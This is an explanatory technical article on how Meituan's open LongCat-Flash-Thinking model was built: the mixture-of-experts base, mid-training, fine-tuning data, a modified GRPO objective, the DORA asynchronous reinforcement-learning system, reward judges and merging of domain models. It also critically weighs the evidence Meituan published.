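# LongCat-Flash-Thinking: Meituan's 2025 reasoning model and how it was trained

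## The model, its base and the training before reinforcement learning

LongCat-Flash-Thinking is a large language model that Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery and e-commerce company, released on 22 September 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working at length, in a "chain of thought", before it answers. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. According to Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking* model card, the weights carry the MIT License, which lets people run, change and sell the model with almost no conditions but gives them no rights to Meituan's trademarks or patents.

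Nearly everything public about how the model was made comes from Meituan, chiefly from its technical report, *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025). The company makes three main claims. It built a system, DORA, that continues reinforcement learning while slow responses are still unfinished. It trained separate copies of the model for science, code and tool use, then merged them. It also reports that the resulting model beats other open models at formal proof and does well at tasks that need tools.

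A few weeks before LongCat-Flash-Thinking, Meituan released its first open model, LongCat-Flash-Chat. Caixin Global (2025) dates that release to 1 September, and VentureBeat dates it to late August. Meituan describes Chat on its *LongCat-Flash-Chat* model card as a "non-thinking" model, meaning it answers without a long chain of thought. Thinking was trained from the same pre-trained network as Chat, LongCat-Flash-Base, rather than from Chat itself. Chat generated most of the example answers for one of Thinking's training stages.

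### The base model

LongCat-Flash-Base has 560 billion parameters (weights). Like the DeepSeek and Qwen models that Meituan compares it with, it is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each MoE layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them to run for each token (a word or a piece of one). The computation needed to process a token therefore depends on the number of active parameters, not on all 560 billion.

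A less common feature is that a third of the experts do no computation. LMSYS's *LongCat-Flash* (2025), a post on how to run the model, lists 512 ordinary experts and 256 "zero-computation" experts, which return their input unchanged. The router picks the same number of experts for every token, so a token gets less processing when more of its experts are zero-computation ones. Meituan reasons that many tokens are easy to predict and need less processing. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives the active parameters as between 18.6 and 31.3 billion per token, with an average of about 27 billion.

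Without a constraint, the router tended to use the free experts too little. Meituan therefore added a controller that adjusts each ordinary expert's chance of selection until its share of tokens reaches a target. During pre-training, the average settled close to 8 ordinary experts per token and the standard deviation across tokens grew to 3, so tokens got very different amounts of computation. This doesn't show that harder tokens got more. A smaller-scale test provides better evidence that the allocation is useful. With the same overall computation budget, a network that could use 4.2 to 7.0 billion parameters per token predicted unseen text better than one that always used 6 billion.

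### Reinforcement learning and a worked example

A base model only continues text. Developers usually use two further methods to train it to solve problems. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate chosen example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of imitating examples, a checker or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the stage when it writes responses is called the rollout.

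Meituan uses a modified form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. GRPO scores each response against the others to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes 16 responses to a maths problem and 4 of them are correct. Each correct response earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. In standard GRPO the advantage of a response is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

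$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the 4 correct responses and lowers it for the tokens in the 12 wrong ones. Rare successes get a bigger push: if only 1 of the 16 had been correct, its advantage would have been about +3.87. (Meituan does not state whether it divides by the standard deviation. Some variants of GRPO leave that step out, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 here.)

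If all 16 responses are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy gets no signal from the problem. GRPO can only strengthen correct responses that the policy already produces some of the time, which is a large part of why the training before reinforcement learning matters.

### The five stages

Meituan took the base model to the finished one in this order:

1. Mid-training continues pre-training on a mix of text with more science, mathematics and programming problems in it.
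2. SFT trains the result on example responses, including some formal proofs and some uses of tools.
3. Reinforcement learning runs separately on copies of the SFT model, for science and mathematics, for code and for tool use. Meituan calls the results "expert models", but each is a complete 560-billion-parameter network and has nothing to do with the experts inside an MoE layer, so "domain models" is a safer name.
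4. Meituan merges the weights of the domain models into a single model.
5. A final round of reinforcement learning covers general work such as creative writing and instruction following, and aims to prevent any loss of safety from the merge.

Meituan says reinforcement learning used nearly 20% as much compute as pre-training, which covered more than 20 trillion tokens in 30 days. The usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token puts pre-training at roughly 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of which is about 6.5 × 10²³. This is only a rough guide to scale, because Meituan gives no absolute figure and does not say whether the percentage refers to operations, chip-hours or something else. The unit could matter a good deal. Memory speed, rather than arithmetic, limits how fast a model can generate text, so a rollout can occupy a chip for a long time while doing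 comparatively few operations. Meituan also does not say how the total was divided between the domain models and the final general round.

### Mid-training and the pilot

Meituan gives two reasons for adding a reasoning-heavy stage before SFT. General pre-training text contains too little science and code, and even the science and code it does contain rarely includes long, explicit chains of thought. Meituan had found that when it fine-tuned base models without this stage and then applied reinforcement learning, scores went up but the models often reasoned in much the same way each time, which hurt them on hard problems.

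The added data consists of mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from academic archives, textbooks and Meituan's own collections, with an emphasis on competition questions, plus programming problems from open competition datasets. Meituan favoured problems that take several steps of reasoning over ones that can be answered by recalling a fact. It compared synthetic answers with reference answers and discarded those that were wrong, repetitive or cut short. A small neural network scored each document for difficulty, and Meituan removed some of the easy documents but kept others for variety. It then mixed the new data with its original mid-training data, in proportions it does not publish, to preserve the model's general abilities.

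Before committing the full model, Meituan ran a pilot on a small in-house MoE model with the same architecture. The measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. To estimate it for a single problem, one generates *n* responses, counts the number *c* that are correct, and computes

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The score on a benchmark is the average of this value over all its problems. The ratio of the two binomial coefficients is the probability that *k* responses, drawn at random from the *n*, are all wrong. For the maths problem above, with 16 responses and 4 correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@8 is 96%. A low *k* measures how reliably a model finds the answer, while a high *k* comes closer to measuring whether it can find the answer at all. The high-*k* figure is worth checking before reinforcement learning, because GRPO gets no learning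 signal from a problem when every response fails.

With the extra reasoning data, pass@1 rose by 27.7% on AIME-24, the 2024 exams of an American mathematics competition for strong school students. It rose by 9.3% on BeyondAIME, a harder set from the Chinese company ByteDance, and by 6.5% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, using those from August 2024 to May 2025. Meituan reports even larger gains at *k* = 64 and *k* = 128, which are probably more important. They suggest that the small model could now solve problems it couldn't solve before, because a model that had only become more consistent would have gained mostly at low *k*.

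Meituan does not say whether these are percentage points or relative gains, and the difference is large for AIME-24. If the starting score were 30%, for example, a gain of 27.7 points would raise it to 57.7%, while a relative gain of 27.7% would raise it only to 38.3%. Meituan seems more likely to mean points, because elsewhere in the report it writes "18%" for a gap of 18 points between two scores.

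It is less clear how well the pilot's results apply to the 560-billion-parameter model. Meituan does not give the small model's size. It describes a trend in which more reasoning data brings better scores, but the chart's caption lists only two models, one with the enhancement and one without, which is too few to establish a trend. Meituan also doesn't mention giving the baseline an equal amount of extra training on ordinary text, so some of the gain may come from longer training. The gain was largest on AIME-24, whose problems had been on the internet for well over a year. Meituan filtered its training data for overlap with test problems, using both rules and similarity of meaning, which lowers the risk of leakage without removing it. Meituan provides no matching before-and-after comparison for the full-size model, and it doesn't show whether the small model's advantage lasts through SFT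 and reinforcement learning.

### The general fine-tuning data

For SFT, Meituan assembled general reasoning data in four areas (science and mathematics, code, logic, and general question answering) and added the specialised proof and tool-use data. The science and mathematics part has several hundred thousand problems with checkable answers.

Most of the work went into deciding which problems to keep. Meituan used a language model as a judge to remove questions that were incomplete or unanswerable. It then had several strong reasoning models attempt each remaining science question. If their majority answer disagreed with the reference answer, Meituan dropped the question, assuming the reference was faulty. It kept code problems only if they had a clear description and at least five tests, and if at least one of the models could write a passing program. Finally, it removed problems as too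 easy if their pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, was above a threshold. It did not apply this last filter to general question answering. Meituan does not disclose the threshold or which models made the attempts.

The pass-rate threshold removes easy problems. The vote and the code check remove problems that existing models consistently get wrong, whether the fault lies with the problem or with the models, so they have presumably removed some of the hardest sound problems along with the flawed ones.

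Meituan produced the responses by rejection sampling. It generated several candidates for each prompt, checked them with rules and other models, and kept the best. Most of the candidates came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, which is a little puzzling because Meituan released Chat as a non-thinking model and this stage was meant to teach long chains of thought. Meituan does not explain how it got long chains of thought from Chat. For the logic puzzles, it instead wrote programs that produce puzzles at three levels of difficulty, trained a small model on them by reinforcement learning, and used that model's correct solutions as the examples.

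Meituan gave extra weight to science and code in the final data mix and trained for two passes over it, with a context length of about 48,000 tokens. All the domain models start from the resulting SFT model.

### Later LongCat models

Meituan has since released newer models. An update of the same size came out in January 2026, and the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) presents it as a model for long tasks that involve tools and changing environments. The Beijing News reporter 秦 (2026), in *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破*, dates the release of LongCat-2.0 to June 2026. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* model card lists 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active per token. LongCat-2.5, which came out on 2 November 2026 according to TechNode's *Meituan launches LongCat-2.5 multimodal AI model for extended coding tasks* (2026), is the same size as LongCat-2.0 and accepts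 images as well as text. Franzen (2026), in *Meituan releases the open weights of its LongCat-2.5 LLM with vision*, reports that its weights came out a week later, again under the MIT License.

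## DORA, the asynchronous reinforcement-learning system

In synchronous training, each policy update waits for the last response in a batch of thousands, and the next rollout waits for the update. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Meituan's fullest account of its system, reports that rollout takes 50 to 80% of each training step, so a few very long responses can keep many chips waiting.

Hu and colleagues give an example from a run on mathematics problems. At step 100 the longest response had 30,720 tokens and the mean was 3,536. If each response has its own slot on a chip, and every token takes equally long to write, the average slot sits idle for

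$$\frac{30{,}720 - 3{,}536}{30{,}720} \approx 88.5\%$$

of the decoding time. At step 20 the figure was about 74%, and it rose as the responses grew longer. Adding chips doesn't help much, because a model writes one token after another and the longest response still takes as long as before.

The 88.5% is closer to an upper bound on waste than to a measurement of it, because a real system can queue more responses than it has slots and the formula leaves out scoring and training. *Seer* (2025), which describes a way to speed up synchronous training, reports that the slow final stretch takes nearly 50% of rollout time. The figure of 30,720 is exactly 30 × 1,024, which matches the run's 30K-token limit, so the response that held up the batch had probably hit the limit without finishing.

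### Dropping long responses, or finishing them under new weights

One common remedy is to start more responses than the batch needs and discard whatever is unfinished once enough are complete. This biases the data towards short answers, so the policy learns to overvalue them. In the earlier example, 4 of 16 responses to a maths problem were correct. If the system drops the 4 slowest, including 3 of the correct ones, only 1 of the remaining 12 is correct. In standard GRPO, the advantage of that response rises from +1.73 to +3.32, while the three long correct responses have no influence.

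Hu and colleagues argue that long responses provide the strongest training signal, but their data only partly support this. Reward variance was highest on problems that the policy solved about half the time, and its responses to those were longer than its responses to easy problems. But its responses were longest on the hardest problems, where reward variance was less than half as high.

Partial rollout keeps the long responses. When new weights arrive, the system pauses every unfinished response and then continues it under the new weights. During generation, the model stores intermediate results for the text so far in a KV-cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess that text for each new token. The old cache doesn't match the new weights, so the system has to rebuild it by running the prompt and the unfinished response through the network again, a computation called prefill. A long response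 may need this extra computation at several updates.

Partial rollout also produces responses in which different tokens come from different versions of the policy. Training corrects for older data with the importance ratio, the probability the current policy gives a token divided by the probability given by the policy that generated it. This correction still works for each token if the system keeps the original probabilities, as *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a report on models trained on Chinese chips, describes. Meituan argues, however, that mixing policy versions within a response could harm convergence.

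### How DORA works

DORA, short for Dynamic ORchestration for Asynchronous rollout, keeps several policy versions running at once. It assigns each prompt to one version, which generates the whole response. After an update, most new prompts go to the latest weights, while unfinished responses continue under the old ones. DORA sends out more prompts than one batch needs and starts training as soon as enough responses are complete. Responses that finish later go into later batches.

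In *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking*, Meituan divides the chips into two groups. Standalone generators mostly write responses. Elastic devices switch between writing responses and the other jobs in the loop. A step then has three phases:

1. In the generation phase, both groups write responses, and each finished one moves on immediately.
2. In the experience-making phase, the elastic devices stop writing and compute the rewards and reference probabilities. The standalone devices briefly load the training software to recalculate the probabilities of the tokens already written, because the software that generates text gives slightly different values. They then go back to writing under the versions they had before.
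3. In the training phase, the elastic devices update the policy while the standalone ones keep writing. When the update is done, the new weights go out to the generators.

If device assignments stayed fixed, the devices serving an old version would empty out as its responses finished, while the latest version would have more prompts than it could handle. A central controller therefore reassigns devices in proportion to the work each version has left. For example, if 16 groups of devices served three versions with 10, 30 and 120 unfinished responses, the controller would give them 1, 3 and 12 groups. It rebalances after every training step, at regular intervals, and whenever the KV-cache nearly fills the available memory. It also gives old versions a few new prompts when they have idle slots, so some responses are stale from the start.

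When DORA reassigns a device, it must move the device's unfinished responses elsewhere. Because a single version of the model generates each entire response, the response's KV-cache remains valid on any device that holds the same version. DORA can copy the cache, which is often tens of gigabytes, and skip the prefill. In a test on a 32-billion-parameter model, reusing the cache cut the average rollout from 183 to 166 seconds, about 9%. That is a modest gain for what Hu and colleagues present as one of DORA's three main mechanisms. However, prefill takes longer with longer contexts and with MoE models, and they did not publish the same test on a large MoE model. They also ran no test without the controller, because the system cannot work without it.

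Finally, DORA limits staleness, the number of updates between the model version that generated a response and the version being trained on it. When a response is about to exceed the limit, the system must either wait for it or discard it, and Meituan's accounts differ on which it does. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* gives an example in which DORA discards two unfinished responses and reschedules their prompts. Hu and colleagues write that DORA discards nothing and that the range of permitted versions moves forward only after every response from the oldest version has gone to training.

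Waiting brings back some of the stall that DORA was designed to remove, while discarding brings back the bias against long responses, though only those that outlast several updates. Since the 2025 description came out with LongCat-Flash-Thinking, Meituan probably discarded some responses when training that model, but it doesn't report how many.

### Speed

Meituan has published speed figures three times, with different models, chips and measures. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* covers a version of DORA extended to agent tasks, in which the model repeatedly calls tools and waits for their results.

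| Source | Model and chips | Compared with | What Meituan timed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking*, September 2025 | 560B MoE, "tens of thousands of accelerators" | Synchronous | Training | More than 3× |
| *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report*, January 2026 | 560B MoE, production jobs | Synchronous | Training | 2× to 4× |
| Hu and colleagues, April 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 64 H800 GPUs | Synchronous | Tokens per second, end to end | 1.65× |
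| | | Partial rollout | Tokens per second, end to end | 1.17× |
| | Qwen2.5-32B, 128 H800 GPUs | Synchronous | Tokens per second, end to end | 2.12× |
| | | Partial rollout | Tokens per second, end to end | 1.11× |
| | MoE of about 500B, 4,096 accelerators | Synchronous | Rollout only | 3.6× on mathematics, up to 6.2× on agent tasks |

The September 2025 figure is the hardest to interpret because Meituan credits it to DORA together with several other optimisations. One of these, compiling the model's operations into a single graph, made rollout 1.5 times faster by itself. Meituan does not say whether the synchronous baseline also used it. If the baseline did not, part of the threefold gain did not come from asynchronous training.

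For January 2026, Meituan reports a "request load ratio" of about 63%, averaged over all generating devices and the whole rollout. The ratio is the share of a device's response capacity in use, so at 63% a device with room for 4 responses handles about 2.5 on average. Meituan says it deliberately gives few new prompts to old model versions, which limits staleness but leaves some capacity unused. It gives no ratio for synchronous training, so the 63% can't be used to calculate a speed-up.

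The tests on Nvidia's H800 chips are the most informative, because Hu and colleagues describe the set-up and include a competitor that also tackles long responses. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on DAPO-Math-17k, a public set of maths problems. Each step used 512 prompts, with 16 responses per prompt. They chose a checkpoint whose responses averaged 2,400 tokens but ran up to 30,000, a spread that suits a system built for uneven lengths. They averaged the results over five steps after a warm-up.

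On 64 chips, the part of rollout that could not overlap with training fell from 14.9 minutes to 1.8, which is the source of the "8.2×" in the paper's abstract. The whole step, which includes other work, became only 1.56 times faster. DORA's own overhead, from rebalancing and moving responses, was about 4% of the total time on both 64 and 128 chips.

DORA's gain over partial rollout was 11 to 18%, depending on the number of chips and whether speed was measured in tokens per second or time per step. Its lead over synchronous training grew with the cluster, while its lead over partial rollout shrank. The published ratios imply that doubling the number of chips raised throughput by about 14% for synchronous training, 46% for DORA and 54% for partial rollout, though two cluster sizes are too few to establish a trend. The partial-rollout baseline also used the same chips for generation and training,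 so differences in layout may account for some of DORA's lead over it.

Hu and colleagues wrote all the baselines themselves, inside Meituan's own framework. This keeps the hardware and software the same, but makes the results depend on how well Meituan built and tuned the competing methods. They acknowledge that they did not run public systems such as veRL, a widely used training framework, or AReaL, an asynchronous system that uses partial rollout, and list that comparison as future work.

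The production test compared DORA only with a synchronous baseline, because running the other baselines at that size would have cost too much. It measured only rollout time, so its 3.6× and 6.2× speedups are not comparable with the end-to-end figures. Hu and colleagues put the end-to-end gain in production at 2 to 4 times, the same range as in January. The agent tasks came from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, which Meituan also uses to evaluate its models, and the paper does not explain whether the training and test problems were separate.

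Meituan has not published how many chips it used to train LongCat-Flash-Thinking. In 2025 it wrote "tens of thousands". In January 2026 it described a set-up with "thousands of accelerators" and, a few paragraphs later, support for tens of thousands. The April test used 4,096. These figures may refer to different jobs, or to totals across several jobs running at once. Meituan describes the production chips as mid-range, with about 60 GB of memory each, and as "non-CUDA", which rules out the usual Nvidia software. It does not name the manufacturer.

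### Whether older responses harm training

DORA's speed would help little if the policy learned less from each step, so Hu and colleagues tracked the average training reward over 100 steps on 72 GPUs. They compared synchronous training with DORA at staleness limits of *K* = 1 and *K* = 3. Both DORA runs stayed close to the synchronous one, but *K* = 3 converged somewhat more slowly than *K* = 1.

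This is reasonable evidence that a little staleness does little harm over a short run. It covers only training reward on a 32-billion-parameter model, with no scores on held-out problems. Hu and colleagues define *K* as the largest number of versions in use at once. Taken literally, this means the *K* = 1 run had only one version, so *K* = 3 would be the only real test of the multi-version design. For production, they report "no quality degradation" but give no numbers.

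They also offer a theoretical argument for letting one version write each response. Simplified, it gives a lower bound on how much an update improves the policy:

$$J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{mix}} \;\geq\; \hat{L} - D - S$$

Here $J_{\text{new}}$ is the expected reward of the updated policy, and $J_{\text{mix}}$ is the expected reward of the mixture of policy versions that generated the batch. $\hat{L}$ is the improvement estimated from the batch, and $D$ is a penalty that grows with the distance between the new policy and the old versions. $S$ is the error from switching versions partway through a response, which occurs because a token's value then depends on which version generates the rest.

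Under DORA, $S$ is zero, but $D$ may be larger than under partial rollout, because DORA finishes a long response with the model version that started it, while partial rollout keeps switching the response to newer weights. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that neither method is better in every case, and their analysis leaves out the corrections that real partial-rollout systems apply. In their own logs, synchronous training, DORA and partial rollout all ended with pass rates between 57% and 60%, with no sign of the harm that Meituan feared from mixing versions.

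In a further test of DORA, groups of 16 responses with no staleness had a pass rate of 58.9%, against 55.6% for groups one update behind. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to difficulty, since harder problems need longer responses, which are more likely to finish after an update. The stale responses had a median length of 1,495 tokens, against 1,015 for those with no staleness. Within each of four difficulty bands, the gap in pass rate fell to about 0.6 percentage points or less.

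The test measured difficulty by each group's own pass rate, which is also the outcome being compared. If staleness reduced a group from 9 correct responses to 7, the group would drop into a harder band and the averages within the bands would barely change. The gap still appears in the number of groups per band, with 46% of the fresh groups in the easiest band and 40% of the stale ones. Difficulty may well explain this, but the test can't separate it from an effect of staleness. A fixed policy's pass rate on each problem would have been a better measure of difficulty.

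Their second comparison, of 141,632 responses from partial rollout, seems to have the same flaw. In its hardest band, the fresh and stale pass rates are both exactly 6.25%, or 1 in 16, as one would expect if all the responses in each group shared a staleness label and only one was correct.

Even a sound version of this test would show only whether a slightly older policy gives worse answers. The policy improved by about 0.11 points per step, so three steps could account for at most about 0.34 points. The larger worry is that outdated data makes the updates unstable. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* treats staleness as a possible cause of collapse, and Meituan changed its training objective partly to guard against it. The reward curves are more direct evidence about that risk than the pass rates.

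### Evidence from other systems

No one outside Meituan appears to have published a test of DORA. *AReaL-DTE* (2026), a paper on sending updated weights to generators, mentions DORA's use of multiple model versions but does not measure it. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) surveys 80 methods, including DORA. It reports that no two asynchronous methods had been compared at the same staleness, and cautions that a speed-up measured on one cluster does not carry over to another. By that reasoning, DORA's figures can't be ranked against those of other systems.

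The best outside evidence for the idea behind DORA comes from Laminar, a system built by the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance. Like DORA, it uses a single version of the model to write each response. It moves long unfinished responses onto a few machines so that the others can switch to new weights. It sets no staleness limit, but no observed response was more than 4 updates behind. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tests the system on up to 1,024 H800 chips with the same maths problems and batch size that Meituan later used, though with responses of at most 16,000 tokens.

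The Laminar team did run the public systems. Laminar was on average 2.56 times as fast as veRL in synchronous mode and 1.39 times as fast as AReaL. It also reached a given level of reward 1.77 times as fast as synchronous veRL with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 1.59 times as fast with a 32-billion-parameter one. Hu and colleagues don't report time to reward for DORA, although that is the measure that combines speed with quality. The comparison with AReaL is less direct than it looks, because AReaL uses different software for both generation and training. Still, this second team found that single-version responses could outperform both alternatives.

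A later system, CadenceRL, follows the same rule on clusters of mixed hardware. Each machine serves one version of the model until its responses have finished or moved elsewhere, and long responses go to chips with faster memory. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 48% more tokens per second than the strongest baseline.

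Other developers have stayed with partial rollout. DeepSeek now uses asynchronous training for nearly all its reinforcement learning, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and allows a response to span several model versions. *TeleChat to Xing4* describes the same choice. *RollVerify* (2026) repairs unfinished responses before they enter training, to reduce the harm from mixed versions. Other work aims to make training tolerate much older data, which would weaken the case for a tight limit. Gholipour and colleagues cite one such method, VCPO, whose developers report stable training with responses up to 128 updates old.

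## The reinforcement-learning recipe: objective, rewards and merged domain models

DORA speeds up training partly by learning from responses generated by older versions of the policy. Meituan warns in *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* that standard GRPO can collapse quickly under these conditions, and gives two causes.

One problem is staleness. GRPO assumes that the policy being trained is close to the one that generated the data, and this becomes less true with each update made after the data was generated. The problem can be worse in an MoE model, because an update may change which experts the router picks for a token and so shift that token's probability sharply.

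The other cause is a numerical mismatch between the engine that generates responses and the one that updates the weights. The generation engine combines and reorders arithmetic operations for speed, so the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical. These errors can build up over a long training run.

### The training objective

For each token $t$ of response $i$, standard GRPO computes

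$$\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

It averages this value over the tokens of each response and then over the $G$ responses in the group, and training maximises the result. Here $A_i$ is the response's advantage and $r_{i,t}$ is the token's importance ratio. The clip function holds the ratio within a narrow range around 1, so that no token moves the policy far in one update. Meituan's version, in slightly simplified notation and with $|y_i|$ for the length of response $i$, is

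$$\frac{1}{G\,T_{\max}}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min(w_{i,t},C)\cdot\max\Big(\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_1,\,1+\varepsilon_2)\,A_i\big),\ B A_i\Big)$$

Meituan removed the KL term, a penalty that grew as the policy moved away from the SFT model. It objects that the usual estimate of this penalty is correct on average but has a biased gradient, and training uses the gradient. That could equally be a reason to adopt a better estimate. Meituan also notes that removing the term helps the policy make substantial changes, and this may have been the more important reason. The drawback is that the objective no longer pulls the policy back towards the SFT model, which had received most of the safety training that Meituan describes.

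Meituan also changed the divisor in the loss. Standard GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so a token in a wrong answer of 20,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a wrong answer of 2,000. A policy can therefore reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by making the answer longer. Meituan divides every response's loss by the same constant, $T_{\max}$, the maximum length allowed in training, which gives every token equal weight.

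Meituan also uses three clipping bounds. When the advantage is positive, $1+\varepsilon_2$ limits how far an update can raise a token's probability. When the advantage is negative, $1-\varepsilon_1$ limits how far an update can lower that probability. The third bound, $B$, covers a case that ordinary clipping does not.

Suppose, with invented values, that a token in a wrong answer has an advantage of −1. The policy version that generated it gave it a probability of 2%, and the current policy gives it 20%, so the ratio is 10. If the ordinary upper limit is 1.2, the inner minimum of −10 and −1.2 is −10, so the clipping has no effect and the token's gradient is weighted ten times as heavily as it would be at a ratio of 1. With $B=5$, the outer maximum of −10 and −5 is −5. This is a constant, so its gradient is zero and the token contributes nothing to the update.

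The outer maximum makes sense only for negative advantages. With an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1, the inner part equals 1, the maximum is 5, and the gradient is again zero. If the printed equation were applied to every token, the policy would learn nothing from ordinary tokens in correct answers. Meituan's description limits $B$ to negative advantages, following dual-clip PPO, which Ye and colleagues published in 2020 for a game-playing system.

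The remaining factor, $\min(w_{i,t},C)$, corrects for the software gap using truncated importance sampling. For each token, $w_{i,t}$ is the probability from the training engine divided by the probability from the generation engine, both computed with the weights used to generate the response. If those probabilities were 0.30 and 0.10, $w_{i,t}$ would be 3, and a cap of $C=2$ would reduce it to 2. A token that hits $C$ still contributes to the update, unlike one that hits $B$.

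Meituan also controls which responses reach this objective. It removes prompts that the policy always or never solves, since they provide no training signal under GRPO. It stores surplus responses and mixes some into later batches, which wastes less data but makes the batches staler. It ignores responses when the code-testing system itself fails. It also ignores responses that reach the length limit, unless they are repetitive, so that a long unfinished attempt does not count as a failure.

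Each of these changes has a plausible rationale, but Meituan publishes no run that leaves one out, so the evidence can't show which changes prevented a collapse or whether the model needed all of them. Meituan also gives no values for the bounds or the cap.

### Rewards

A second language model judges the policy's responses to science and mathematics questions. It reads the question, the reference answer and the response, and reasons about them before deciding whether the response is correct. Fixed rules are less reliable because one answer can take many forms, such as $a^2-b^2$ and $(a+b)(a-b)$. On a set of examples labelled by people, rules were right 80.9% of the time, compared with 94.0% for a judge that answered without reasoning and 98.8% for the reasoning judge.

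The last improvement is more important than it looks, because GRPO amplifies the judge's mistakes on hard problems. If all 16 responses in a group are wrong but the judge accepts one by mistake, the group no longer counts as all wrong, so it passes the filter, and the accepted response gets an advantage of about +3.87 in standard GRPO. If a judge wrongly accepted 6% of wrong answers, and its errors were independent, about 63% of all-wrong groups would have at least one response accepted by mistake. At 1.2%, about 18% would.

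Those two rates hold only if the judges err equally often in both directions. Meituan reports only overall accuracy, not how often the judges accept wrong answers or reject right ones, and it doesn't give the size of the test set. A fixed test set also can't show how a judge performs after a policy has learned over many updates what the judge accepts.

Code is simpler to score. Meituan runs each program against tests in a cluster of isolated environments that supports more than 20 programming languages.

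For tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing, Meituan trained a preference model on comparisons labelled by both people and models. It scores the final answer without access to the chain of thought, so this reward doesn't encourage reasoning that merely looks good or discourage reasoning that is muddled or misleading.

### Training the domains apart

Meituan reports that training on mixed domains often caused "negative transfer", meaning that learning in one domain hurt performance in another. It blames large shifts between batches, which occur because response lengths differ by domain. DORA probably makes this worse because it trains first on whichever responses finish first, so domains with short responses will tend to fill the early batches. Training on one domain after another avoids some of the problem, but makes it hard to go back and improve an earlier skill.

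Meituan therefore trained three copies of the SFT model separately. For science and code, it had the SFT model attempt each problem several times and kept those with a balance of right and wrong answers. It also removed multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from the science set because a correct guess can earn the reward.

The science copy had a context limit of 64,000 tokens throughout. Meituan gave it harder problems as training went on and adjusted the upper clipping bound for positive advantages to keep the run stable. The code copy's limit started at 48,000 tokens and rose to 56,000 and then 64,000, each time after the longest tenth of its responses had come close to the limit. The tool-use copy's limit stayed at 48,000. At this stage, its "agentic" training used mathematics problems that require tools, each with a reference answer and a grading rubric, rather than the customer-service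 tasks in Meituan's evaluations. The copy also received an extra reward for correctly formatted tool calls.

### Merging the domain models

Meituan merges the domain models using their task vectors, which are the differences between each domain model's weights and those of the SFT model. It first scales the vectors to similar sizes, so that a domain whose training moved the weights further does not dominate. It then sets a random share of the changes to zero, because it considers many of them redundant. Finally, for each weight, it removes changes that go against the majority direction.

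Suppose that, after scaling, the three domain models change one weight by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1, and that random dropping removes none of these changes. The majority direction is up, so Meituan erases the −0.1 and keeps +0.4 and +0.2. A plain average of the original changes would have been about +0.17. The two remaining changes average +0.3 and sum to +0.6, but Meituan doesn't say how it combines them. It also doesn't report what share of changes it drops at random. DARE, the method it adapts for this step, scales up the remaining changes to compensate for the dropped ones.

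Meituan calls the merged model "nearly Pareto-optimal". A model is Pareto-optimal if no alternative does better in one domain without doing worse in another. The evidence is a chart of the merged model's performance after the three reinforcement-learning runs, which Meituan cites as proof that the model excels in all three domains. Such a chart can show that merging kept the skills of the domain models. To show that no other way of training would have done better, Meituan would also need at least a comparison with a mixed-domain model trained with the same compute, but it gives no scores or settings for the mixed runs it abandoned.

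### Independent tests of mixing and merging

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) makes this comparison on a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. It uses GRPO to train five copies for 400 steps each, on one domain each: mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use. A sixth copy trains for 1,000 steps on a mixture of all five. The paper combines the five separate copies in several ways, including TIES, which drops small changes and those that go against the majority, and SCE, the source of Meituan's erasing step. It also tests distillation, which trains one model to imitate the five.

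| Method | Average score on nine benchmarks | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-domain training | 61.2 | 10,051 |
| Separate training, plain average of weights | 53.7 | 15,779 |
| Separate training, SCE | 60.7 | 15,779 |
| Separate training, TIES with DARE | 60.8 | 15,779 |
| Separate training, TIES | 61.0 | 15,779 |
| Separate training, distillation | 61.6 | 17,230 |

(The mixed model's average and the totals for GPU-hours are calculations from the published figures. They leave out the negligible cost of merging weights.)

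A plain average, which divides each domain's changes by five, scored about 7 points below the more careful merging methods. Those methods came within half a point of mixed training, which supports Meituan's view that merging can preserve most of what the models learn in separate training.

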